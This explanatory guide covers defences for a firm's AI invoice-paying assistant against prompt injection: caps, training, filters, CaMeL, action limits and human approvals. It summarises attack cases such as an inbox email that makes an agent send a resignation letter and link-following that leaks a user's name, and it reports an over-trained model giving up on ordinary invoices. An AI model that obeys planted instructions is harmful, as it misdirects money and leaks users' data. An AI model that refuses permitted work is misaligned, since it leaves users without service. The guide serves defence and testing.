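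Most injections are meant to gain control, as in the repeated attempts to get a payment through. Nearly all the incidents in Help Net Security's summary of OWASP's 2026 review involve stolen data or attackers running their own code, and none is an overload attack. A payment to the wrong account takes no more computing than a payment to the right one, so limits on tokens and time do almost nothing to prevent fraud. A firm that buys protection against denial of service still has to protect its payment tool.

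### What an attack could cost

Kumar and colleagues quote list prices of $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. At $20, a price between the two, suppose that planted text adds 20,000 output tokens to each of 10,000 requests:

10,000 × 20,000 = 200 million tokens

200 × $20 = $4,000

At $10 the attack would cost $2,000, and at $50 it would cost $10,000. The small firm won't handle 10,000 requests in a month, so it would lose much less. A company that sells the same assistant to several hundred firms could reach that number of requests quickly, for example if all the assistants looked up suppliers on one poisoned page.

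The calculation covers only output, which is often a small part of an agent's bill. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) reports that output accounted for 10.4 per cent of the charges for 2,848 agent runs. About 80 per cent went on caching, in which the provider stores text it has already processed and charges a lower rate to read it again. A puzzle planted to lengthen the reasoning mostly adds output, so it would be wrong to multiply the $4,000 by ten. But for an attack that works through repeated tool calls, an estimate based on output alone could be far too low.

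### Setting caps, and when a cap denies service

The firm should measure its ordinary work before choosing any limits, because it can't rely on the assistant to estimate them. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the agents' predictions of their token use correlated only weakly to moderately with their actual use. It also found that a few tasks used far more tokens than the rest, so a limit based on the average would stop legitimate work.

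Suppose a typical invoice takes 2,000 output tokens, and the heaviest genuine task of the month is a long statement from a supplier. The firm could set its caps a little above what that statement needs. All these numbers are invented for illustration:

| Limit on one task | Heaviest genuine task | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens, including reasoning | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Steps | 15 | 20 |
| Time | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
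| Spending, including input | $0.45 | $0.60 |

The token cap limits long reasoning. The step cap ends a loop of short calls, and the time cap ends a task in which a tool never responds, since the task may use no tokens while it waits. The spending cap limits the cost of growing input.

With the token cap in place, an attack on a typical invoice can add at most 6,000 output tokens instead of 20,000. Over 10,000 requests, the extra output would cost $1,200 instead of $4,000. The total still rises with every request, so the firm also needs a daily spending cap. If it handles 50 tasks a day at an average of $0.15, it normally spends $7.50 a day and might set the cap at $15.

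That daily cap limits the firm's spending, but it also lets an attacker shut down the assistant. If 25 emails each push a task to its $0.60 limit, they use up the $15, and the assistant stops until the next day. A cap that is too low can also block legitimate work without any attacker. If the firm had set the token cap at 5,000, the long statement would fail every month.

The design of the cap affects how many tasks the agent completes. Zhang and colleagues compared two spending limits on 24 long tasks. With a fixed limit of $0.10, the agent completed 13. When ordinary software released more money after verifying that the agent had made progress, the agent completed 22. Software outside the model has to do this verification, because a malicious tool can report false progress, as the tools built by Zhou and colleagues did. At the invoice firm, the software could release more of the budget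 each time it matched another invoice to an order.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller system, in which software outside the agent divides each job into steps with separate budgets. Before sending a model call, the software reserves the most that the call could cost. Limits that add up costs afterwards can stop the next call but not the one that goes over budget. On ordinary tasks with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, the system succeeded 76 per cent of the time, as did an agent with the same list of steps but no budgets of this kind.

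Under attack, the results depended on the attacker's method. When a tool returned a huge block of repeated text, the system cut token use by 76.9 per cent, and the success rate was only 3 percentage points lower than without it. When false timeouts led the agent to keep retrying, the system cut token use by only 5.1 per cent. Under the strongest attack that kept adding text to the context, the system saved 22.5 per cent of tokens, but its budgets also helped the attacker by lowering the agent's success rate from 57 to 43 per cent.

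Interrupted tasks need a way to continue. Chen and colleagues set aside 10 per cent of the total budget for this and allowed at most three attempts per task, starting from the last point the software had verified. When they removed this reserve, task success under the three kinds of attack fell from 55–64 per cent to 21–31 per cent. A hard stop with no recovery may therefore be more disruptive than the attack it is meant to contain.

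The invoice firm can use a simpler version. When a task reaches its cap, the software should save the finished work and pass the rest to a person. The firm should also divide the daily budget, for example by keeping $10 for known suppliers and $5 for everyone else. A stranger's emails could then use up the $5 and delay mail from other new contacts, but invoices from known suppliers would still go through. A hacked supplier account could still use up the $10, so each supplier needs a limit too.

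### Testing the invoice assistant

The firm can test for overload without writing a working attack. Chen and colleagues used oversized tool results, repeated extra text and false timeouts, and a tester can produce harmless versions of all three on the test copy of the assistant. Before starting, the firm should set a hard spending limit on the test account with the model provider, so that a fault in the caps doesn't run up a large bill.

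1. Run a normal day's invoices several times and record the input, output and reasoning tokens, steps, time and cost of each task. Take the figures from the provider's usage records, since the assistant's own account may be wrong.
2. Repeat the run with one tool returning a very long result, then with a tool that times out several times in a row. Check that each cap stops the task where it should.
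3. Include the heaviest genuine task in every run. If it fails when there is no attack, the cap is too low.
4. Use up the budget for new senders on purpose, and check that invoices from known suppliers still go through.
5. Compare the share of genuine tasks completed and the cost per completed task with the figures from the normal run. A low total bill is no success if the assistant has stopped working.

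Forced refusal needs its own test, because a refusal uses few resources and won't trigger any of the caps. The tester can put six emailed invoices in the inbox and make the software that connects to the model return a refusal whenever one particular email is in the context. An application that loads all six emails together will probably fail on all of them, while one that handles each email in its own session should fail only on that one.

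The tester should then check what happens to the refused email. It could be a genuine invoice that a filter misjudged, so the application shouldn't retry it with the same context or quietly skip it. The application should record which email was in the context and send that email to someone at the firm to review. By the end of the test, it should also have processed the other five invoices. A sudden rise in refusals should raise an alert, as Frichette recommends.

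## Choosing defences: trained resistance, filters and limits on actions

Caps on tokens and steps do little to prevent fraud, so the firm needs other ways to keep payments from going to the wrong account. It can use three layers of defence. Training makes a model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, and filters and markings are meant to expose those instructions as they come in. Limits on actions restrict what the assistant can do if it follows them anyway.

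| Layer | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Many injections, including some new ones | Ordinary tasks, if the model becomes too cautious | An unfamiliar technique gets through |
| Filters and marking | Mostly text that resembles known attacks | Genuine messages blocked by mistake | A fraudulent email reads like a genuine one |
| Limits on actions | Whatever the limit forbids, even if the model is deceived | Tasks that need the forbidden action | The rule has a gap, or a person approves the wrong thing |

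### Training a model to resist

An "instruction hierarchy" is a ranking, learned in training, that puts the system prompt above the user and tool results last. It comes with the model, so a buyer pays nothing extra for it, but it can fail badly against a persistent attacker. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model trained this way, on 40 tasks. One automated attacker got the model to carry out the planted action in 20 tasks and another in 37, each with about 250 tries per task. As Help Net Security points out, the tasks were hard to defend, chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them with a different, unprotected model. The test also doesn't show how much the hierarchy helped, because there was no version of GPT-OSS-20B without it for comparison.

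Adversarial training goes further. The developer has an automated attacker write injections, keeps the ones that work, and trains the model to do the user's task in spite of them. In one common form, the model earns a reward for each practice task:

reward = U × (1 − A)

U is 1 if the model finishes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task. A model that refuses everything therefore scores zero. But a model gets the same zero for stopping too early as for obeying the attacker, so the score doesn't indicate which mistake to correct.

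OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used this approach on the agent in Atlas, its web browser. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the text and tries again several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because they don't get the agent's full reasoning.

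One attack it found was an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025. It also used the records to improve monitoring and the safety instructions around the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the updated agent notices this email and asks the user what to do. OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell from its account how much the update helped.

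Training a model on more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence. In November 2026, He and colleagues compared two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection of injections, then tested both copies against three attacks that neither had been trained on. The most successful of these hijacked the PISmith-trained copy in 19 of 40 tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained copy in 11.

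The copy trained on more attacks was easier to hijack in three of the four combinations of model and training method tested. Two of those three results were close, at 11 hijacked tasks against 10 and 8 against 6. In the fourth combination, the copy trained on more attacks did slightly better, with 5 hijacked tasks against 6. These comparisons are with the copy trained on fewer attacks, not with the untrained model.

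He and colleagues think the attack programs keep rewording a few tricks, such as telling the agent that its task is already finished. Their own program earns extra reward for a working attack that uses a new technique. Its collection of attacks was the largest of the three and produced the strongest defence in all four combinations, so size does no harm in itself. A buyer who hears that a vendor trained on thousands of attacks should therefore ask how many different techniques they included.

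Training can also make an agent worse at its job. Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, finished 39 of 97 ordinary tasks before training and only 15 after one form of it. It probably learned to give up whenever a document contained anything phrased like an order, as invoices often do ("please pay within 14 days"). The full method that He and colleagues propose avoided this loss on both small models.

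The method trains the agent to check that every action serves a goal the user set. Outside text may supply details but can't add a new goal. This check would have stopped the resignation letter, but it wouldn't stop a false account number on an invoice, because the owner did ask the assistant to pay the invoice and the account number is one of the details.

### Marking and filtering what comes in

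An application can mark outside text, for example with special separators, to remind the model that the text is data. David C lists this among the ways to make injection harder, and it takes little effort. In tests by He and colleagues on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks, a version called Spotlighting made almost no difference against an attack that forged the markers of a conversation. The attack succeeded in 45.7 per cent of cases with Spotlighting and 46.2 per cent without it. Repeating the user's request after the outside text cut the rate to 17.4 per cent.

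Filters are separate programs, often small language models, that check whether a text contains an injection. In the same tests, Meta's PromptGuard filter blocked every plain command to ignore earlier instructions, but attacks that imitated the agent's own tool formats still succeeded 31 per cent of the time. David C says it is hopeless to try to block every variant by its wording, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He advises buyers to be wary of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

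A persuasive business email is even harder to filter, because a genuine notice of new bank details can have the same wording as a fraudulent one. A filter with access only to the email can't check whether the supplier changed banks, and a stricter filter would also block genuine notices.

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the firm gets 1,000 emails a month, two of them fraudulent, and the filter catches 90 per cent of attacks while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of genuine mail. It would flag about two attacks and ten genuine emails. If the filter deletes what it flags, the firm loses ten genuine emails, some of which may be invoices. In the AgentDojo tests, PromptGuard discarded the whole tool result whenever it raised an alarm, and the agent completed far fewer of its users' tasks under attack than it did with no defence. The firm should have a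 person review flagged mail instead of letting the filter delete it.

### How much safeguards added in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic scans all the untrusted content that enters Claude's context in its browser extension and changes how Claude behaves when it detects an attack. In 2025 it compared three set-ups against an attacker that combined techniques known to work. These percentages are shares of the attacks each model encountered:

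| Model | No safeguards | First safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |

The first safeguards barely reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.5, while the improved ones stopped more than four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from being told that a product "has safeguards", and needs the attack success rates with and without them for the version on sale.

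For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, VentureBeat reports that the share of successful attack attempts fell from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent when safeguards were on and the model reasoned before acting. Professional testers made ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios, or 1,290 in all, so the number of successes fell from about 406 to six or seven. Those six or seven could all have come from one scenario or each from a different one, so testers succeeded at least once in somewhere between 0.8 and 5.4 per cent of scenarios. With safeguards on and reasoning off, no attempt succeeded.

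The 8.0 and 31.5 per cent figures come from tests with different attackers and scenarios, so they don't show that Opus 4.8 is weaker than Opus 4.5. The safeguards helped less in coding, where they lowered the attackers' success rate per attempt from 7.03 to 2.09 per cent.

The browser safeguards are part of Anthropic's own products. A developer who uses Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's programming interface gets the model without them, so the 0.5 per cent figure wouldn't apply to an invoice assistant built that way. The firm should ask its supplier in writing which safeguards its version includes.

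### Limits that hold when the model is deceived

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. Ordinary software enforces this limit, so it holds however convincing the text is.

David C recommends a simple rule from an online exchange between two developers. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can email the firm a request but can't make a payment or read other people's mail, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either while the stranger's email is in its context. If the context contains several emails, the assistant should have only the privileges of the least trusted sender for the whole session. It can regain its other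 privileges only in a new session where the software has kept that email out of the context.

The "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three abilities that lets an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Willison thinks this is the only dependable protection for people who combine tools themselves, because he considers the 95 per cent detection rate that filter vendors advertise a failing grade in security.

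The third ability, sending data out, is usually the easiest to remove. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began offering to personal accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests. An attacker can still use an injection to distort an answer, but will find it much harder to get data out.

Such limits can have gaps. Claude's tool for opening web pages accepted only addresses that the user had typed, a search had returned, or an already opened page had linked to. This stopped an attacker from having it write private data into a new address. But in July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul used the links on opened pages to make Claude spell out a user's name through its choice of which links to follow. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow those links. The fix works however an attacker words the instructions,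 which is the main advantage of this kind of limit over a filter.

The trifecta is about stolen data, and the invoice firm is more worried about stolen money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. Without human supervision or some other reliable check, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
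- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

The invoice assistant has all three, since it reads strangers' mail (A), has access to the bank account (B) and can make payments (C). The firm could drop A by accepting mail only from known suppliers, though an attacker could still send mail from a hacked supplier account. It could drop B by connecting the assistant to a test bank account, but that would only be useful for testing, because the assistant couldn't pay real invoices. The only option that leaves the firm with a working invoice assistant is to restrict C, so that the assistant prepares payments and something else has to validate them.

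Meta warns that an agent can follow the rule and still fail, for instance if a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't cover less serious results of an injection, such as false information in an answer. These can still be serious for this firm, because an assistant with no payment tool could tell the owner that the new account is correct, and the owner could then make the payment.

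### How CaMeL separates the plan from the mail

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, puts these limits into the structure of the agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat it as an advanced form of an earlier design with two models, one that can use tools but never reads outside text and one that reads outside text but has no tools. For the invoice assistant, it would work like this:

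1. The owner asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices. The first model receives only this request and hasn't read any mail.
2. It writes a short computer program: fetch the new emails, extract the invoice details from each, and pay.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. When the program needs something from an email, the software gives the email to the second model, which returns the amount or the invoice number.
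4. The software stores each value under a name such as "amount 1". The first model can use the name in its program, but never reads the value.
5. When the program calls the payment tool, the software fills in the values. Because it has followed each value through the program, it can also check where the value came from and refuse the call if a rule forbids that source.

An email can't add a step to the program, which was complete before anyone opened the email, but it can change the values the program uses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can't redirect the message, but it can change its contents. At the invoice firm, a program that takes the account number from the email would pay the attacker while still following its plan. CaMeL protects the payment only if a rule in step 5 requires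 account numbers to come from somewhere other than the email.

He and colleagues ran CaMeL and several other defences on AgentDojo. The table shows their averages for Qwen3-4B over five kinds of attack, with 420 test cases for each. The last column covers 97 tasks without any attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task finished under attack | User's task finished without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
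| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Marking outside text (Spotlighting) | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard filter | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard filter | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| Training by He and colleagues | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

With CaMeL, the agent finished 56 of the 97 ordinary tasks instead of 60 on Qwen, and 40 instead of 39 on Llama-3.1-8B. The loss in completed tasks was larger under attack, at 7 percentage points on Qwen and 5 on Llama. CaMeL works best when the agent can decide on its steps in advance. It can't do this for a request such as "read this email and do whatever it asks", because the steps depend on the email. Paying invoices suits CaMeL better, because the steps stay the same and only the values change.

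Training did better than CaMeL in the table, but only against five fixed attack texts. Attackers that kept rewriting their texts succeeded against the trained models in up to 4 of 40 tasks, and the researchers didn't run those attackers on CaMeL or the filters. They were also comparing their own method with other people's, on small models. A new technique may raise the low attack success rate of a trained model, whereas in CaMeL no wording can add a tool call to a program that is already written.

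### Approvals and standing permissions

Many products ask a person to approve risky actions, but this works only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users of its coding agent stop paying close attention when they get a prompt before every command or file change, a problem the company calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe.

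A controlled test gave more worrying results. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and partway through each session they received one prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6 per cent refused. Auto mode, in which a separate classifier judges each action, would have blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. According to the developer site Hyrax, the testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

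Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a stake in how the comparison came out. The testers may also have taken less care with a paid exercise than they would with their own money. Still, a firm shouldn't count on an owner who approves 40 payments every Friday to notice the one with a changed account.

Hyrax also reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that people pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the assistant should still ask for approval seldom, and only for actions that matter. An action needs approval if the firm can't easily undo it, if it sends private information to someone new, or if it changes what the assistant may do later.

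For routine work, the owner can give a standing permission, which approves a class of actions in advance. It should be narrow enough that the worst action it allows is tolerable. For example, "Pay this supplier up to £2,000 a month, to the account on record, for invoices that match an order" leaves an attacker very little to gain, whereas "Pay our suppliers" is too broad. The permission should expire, for example after a year, and the assistant must not be able to edit it.

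| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read mail, sort invoices, draft replies | The assistant |
| Pay a known supplier for an invoice that matches an order, within the limit | The assistant, under a standing permission |
| Pay an invoice with no matching order or above the limit | The owner, each time |
| Send the firm's information to an address not on file | The owner, each time |
| Add a supplier, or change bank details or a phone number | A person, after a check outside email |
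| Change a limit or a standing permission | The owner, in a separate settings screen |

The approval screen has to show the actual action. For a payment, that means the payee, the full account number and the amount, taken from the call that the software is about to make. A button under the sentence "Pay the Hartley invoice as discussed?" doesn't let the owner check these details. OpenAI's Safe Url similarly shows the user the data itself when it asks for confirmation. Text from the email shouldn't appear on the approval screen as an explanation, because an attacker could use it to mislead the person reading it.

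Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that reviewing an email takes little effort on a computer but is much harder by voice. Even a careful reader can miss data hidden in characters that the screen doesn't display. An account number has no room for hidden data, so it is a good thing to ask a person to check.

Specific requests also help. OpenAI advises Atlas users against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for planted text to steer the agent. The owner should ask the assistant to pay the invoices that match this week's orders rather than to deal with the inbox.

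### The dispute over a cure

David C doubts that anyone will ever remove the risk entirely, and writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

The Decoder objected that the comparison with scams shifts responsibility onto users. It argued that people fall for scams through inattention or trust and can be trained to be more careful, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical weakness that only developers can fix. OpenAI's post ends with advice to users but mostly describes what the company itself is doing. The objection is stronger for a firm that buys an assistant, since the firm can't retrain the model and has to rely on limits around it.

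By the following summer, the case that defences could nearly eliminate prompt injection looked much stronger, partly because of the browser test that The Decoder reported, in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded with auto mode on. Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, also tested coding agents on 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. An Anthropic employee wrote that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta".

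Willison would like to believe it but wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second package before testing, as many legitimate packages do. He doesn't see how auto mode could detect it if the second package steals data. The agent would be following normal instructions for a normal task, much as the invoice assistant would be with a false account number.

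These claims are compatible. David C and OpenAI doubt that anyone can rule out every injection. That is a judgement about how language models work, which no number of failed attacks can refute, but it does not establish how often attacks will succeed. The tests cover only particular products with their safeguards on, and only the attacks their testers devised. Again assuming a random sample, zero successes in 72 scenarios are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4 per cent. If independent testers keep getting zeros, the remaining risk in those products may become small enough for many uses.

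The dispute has limited relevance to the invoice firm because neither test covers an assistant that a supplier built on the bare model and connected to a bank. Even a complete defence against hidden instructions wouldn't protect the firm from an invoice with a false account number.

### A design for the invoice assistant

The firm can remove that danger by never letting new bank details take effect on the basis of an email alone. The design proposed below has not been tested. It borrows the separation of reading from acting and adds the kind of phone check a careful accounts department would make.

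1. **Reading.** A model with no tools reads each email and its attachments in a separate session. It fills in a form with the supplier's number, the invoice number, the amount, the due date and the account number printed on the invoice. Ordinary software rejects any entry of the wrong type, such as a supplier number that isn't on the firm's list. No free text goes any further.
2. **Matching.** The software compares the form with the firm's orders and supplier record. It closes an order once the firm has paid for it, so a second invoice for the same goods won't match.
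3. **Paying.** The payment tool accepts a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. It has no field for an account number, and looks up the account in the supplier record, which the assistant can't edit. Matching invoices within the standing permission go through, and the owner decides on the rest.
4. **Holding.** If the account on the invoice differs from the one on record, the software holds that invoice and passes it to a person. The supplier's other invoices go through as usual, so a stranger can't stop them with a single forged one.
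5. **Calling.** That person phones the supplier on a number that has been on record for at least 90 days and asks for the new account number. The waiting period protects against an attacker who gets the phone number changed first.
6. **Entering.** The person types in the account number heard on the phone, without copying it from the email. The screen shows the old and new accounts in full, the number called and the name of the caller. If the firm has a second person available, that person approves the change.

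An attacker whose email completely deceives the reading model can waste some of the staff's time but can't choose where the money goes. If the model enters the attacker's account in the form, the account won't match the record, and the software holds the invoice. If the model enters the supplier's usual account, the payment goes to the supplier. An invoice with a false amount has to match an open order or wait for the owner, and any money paid still goes to a company that the firm knows.

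The assistant's other tools need similar limits. It can send strangers only a fixed acknowledgement, and a person must review longer replies. It can't store account numbers in its notes, so an attacker can't plant one there for later use. A separate session with no access to mail or the bank can look up new suppliers on the web.

The remaining risks are fraud risks that the firm would face even without an assistant, and it can handle them with ordinary controls. A criminal could pose as a new supplier, so adding a supplier needs its own check, starting from contact details that the firm found itself. An employee of the supplier could be dishonest, or someone at the firm could skip the call on a busy day.

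The phone check takes little time. If the firm has 60 suppliers and each changes banks about once in ten years, it will make about six calls a year for genuine changes, plus one for every forged request that is held. At 15 minutes a call, the genuine changes take an hour and a half a year. The bigger drawback is that the assistant can no longer settle an unusual invoice or answer a supplier's question by itself.

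A resistant model and a good filter are still worth having because they reduce the number of false forms, held invoices and misleading summaries people have to deal with. But the firm should put the limits in place first, since they protect the money even if the model and the filter both fail.

The firm can test the limits without writing any attacks. On the test copy, the tester replaces the reading model with a simple program that fills in the form with whatever the tester chooses, including the worst entries the software will accept. The tester then tries to get a payment sent to an account that isn't on record. If such a payment goes through, the design still relies on the model's judgement somewhere, and the firm should find where before it connects the assistant to the real bank account.
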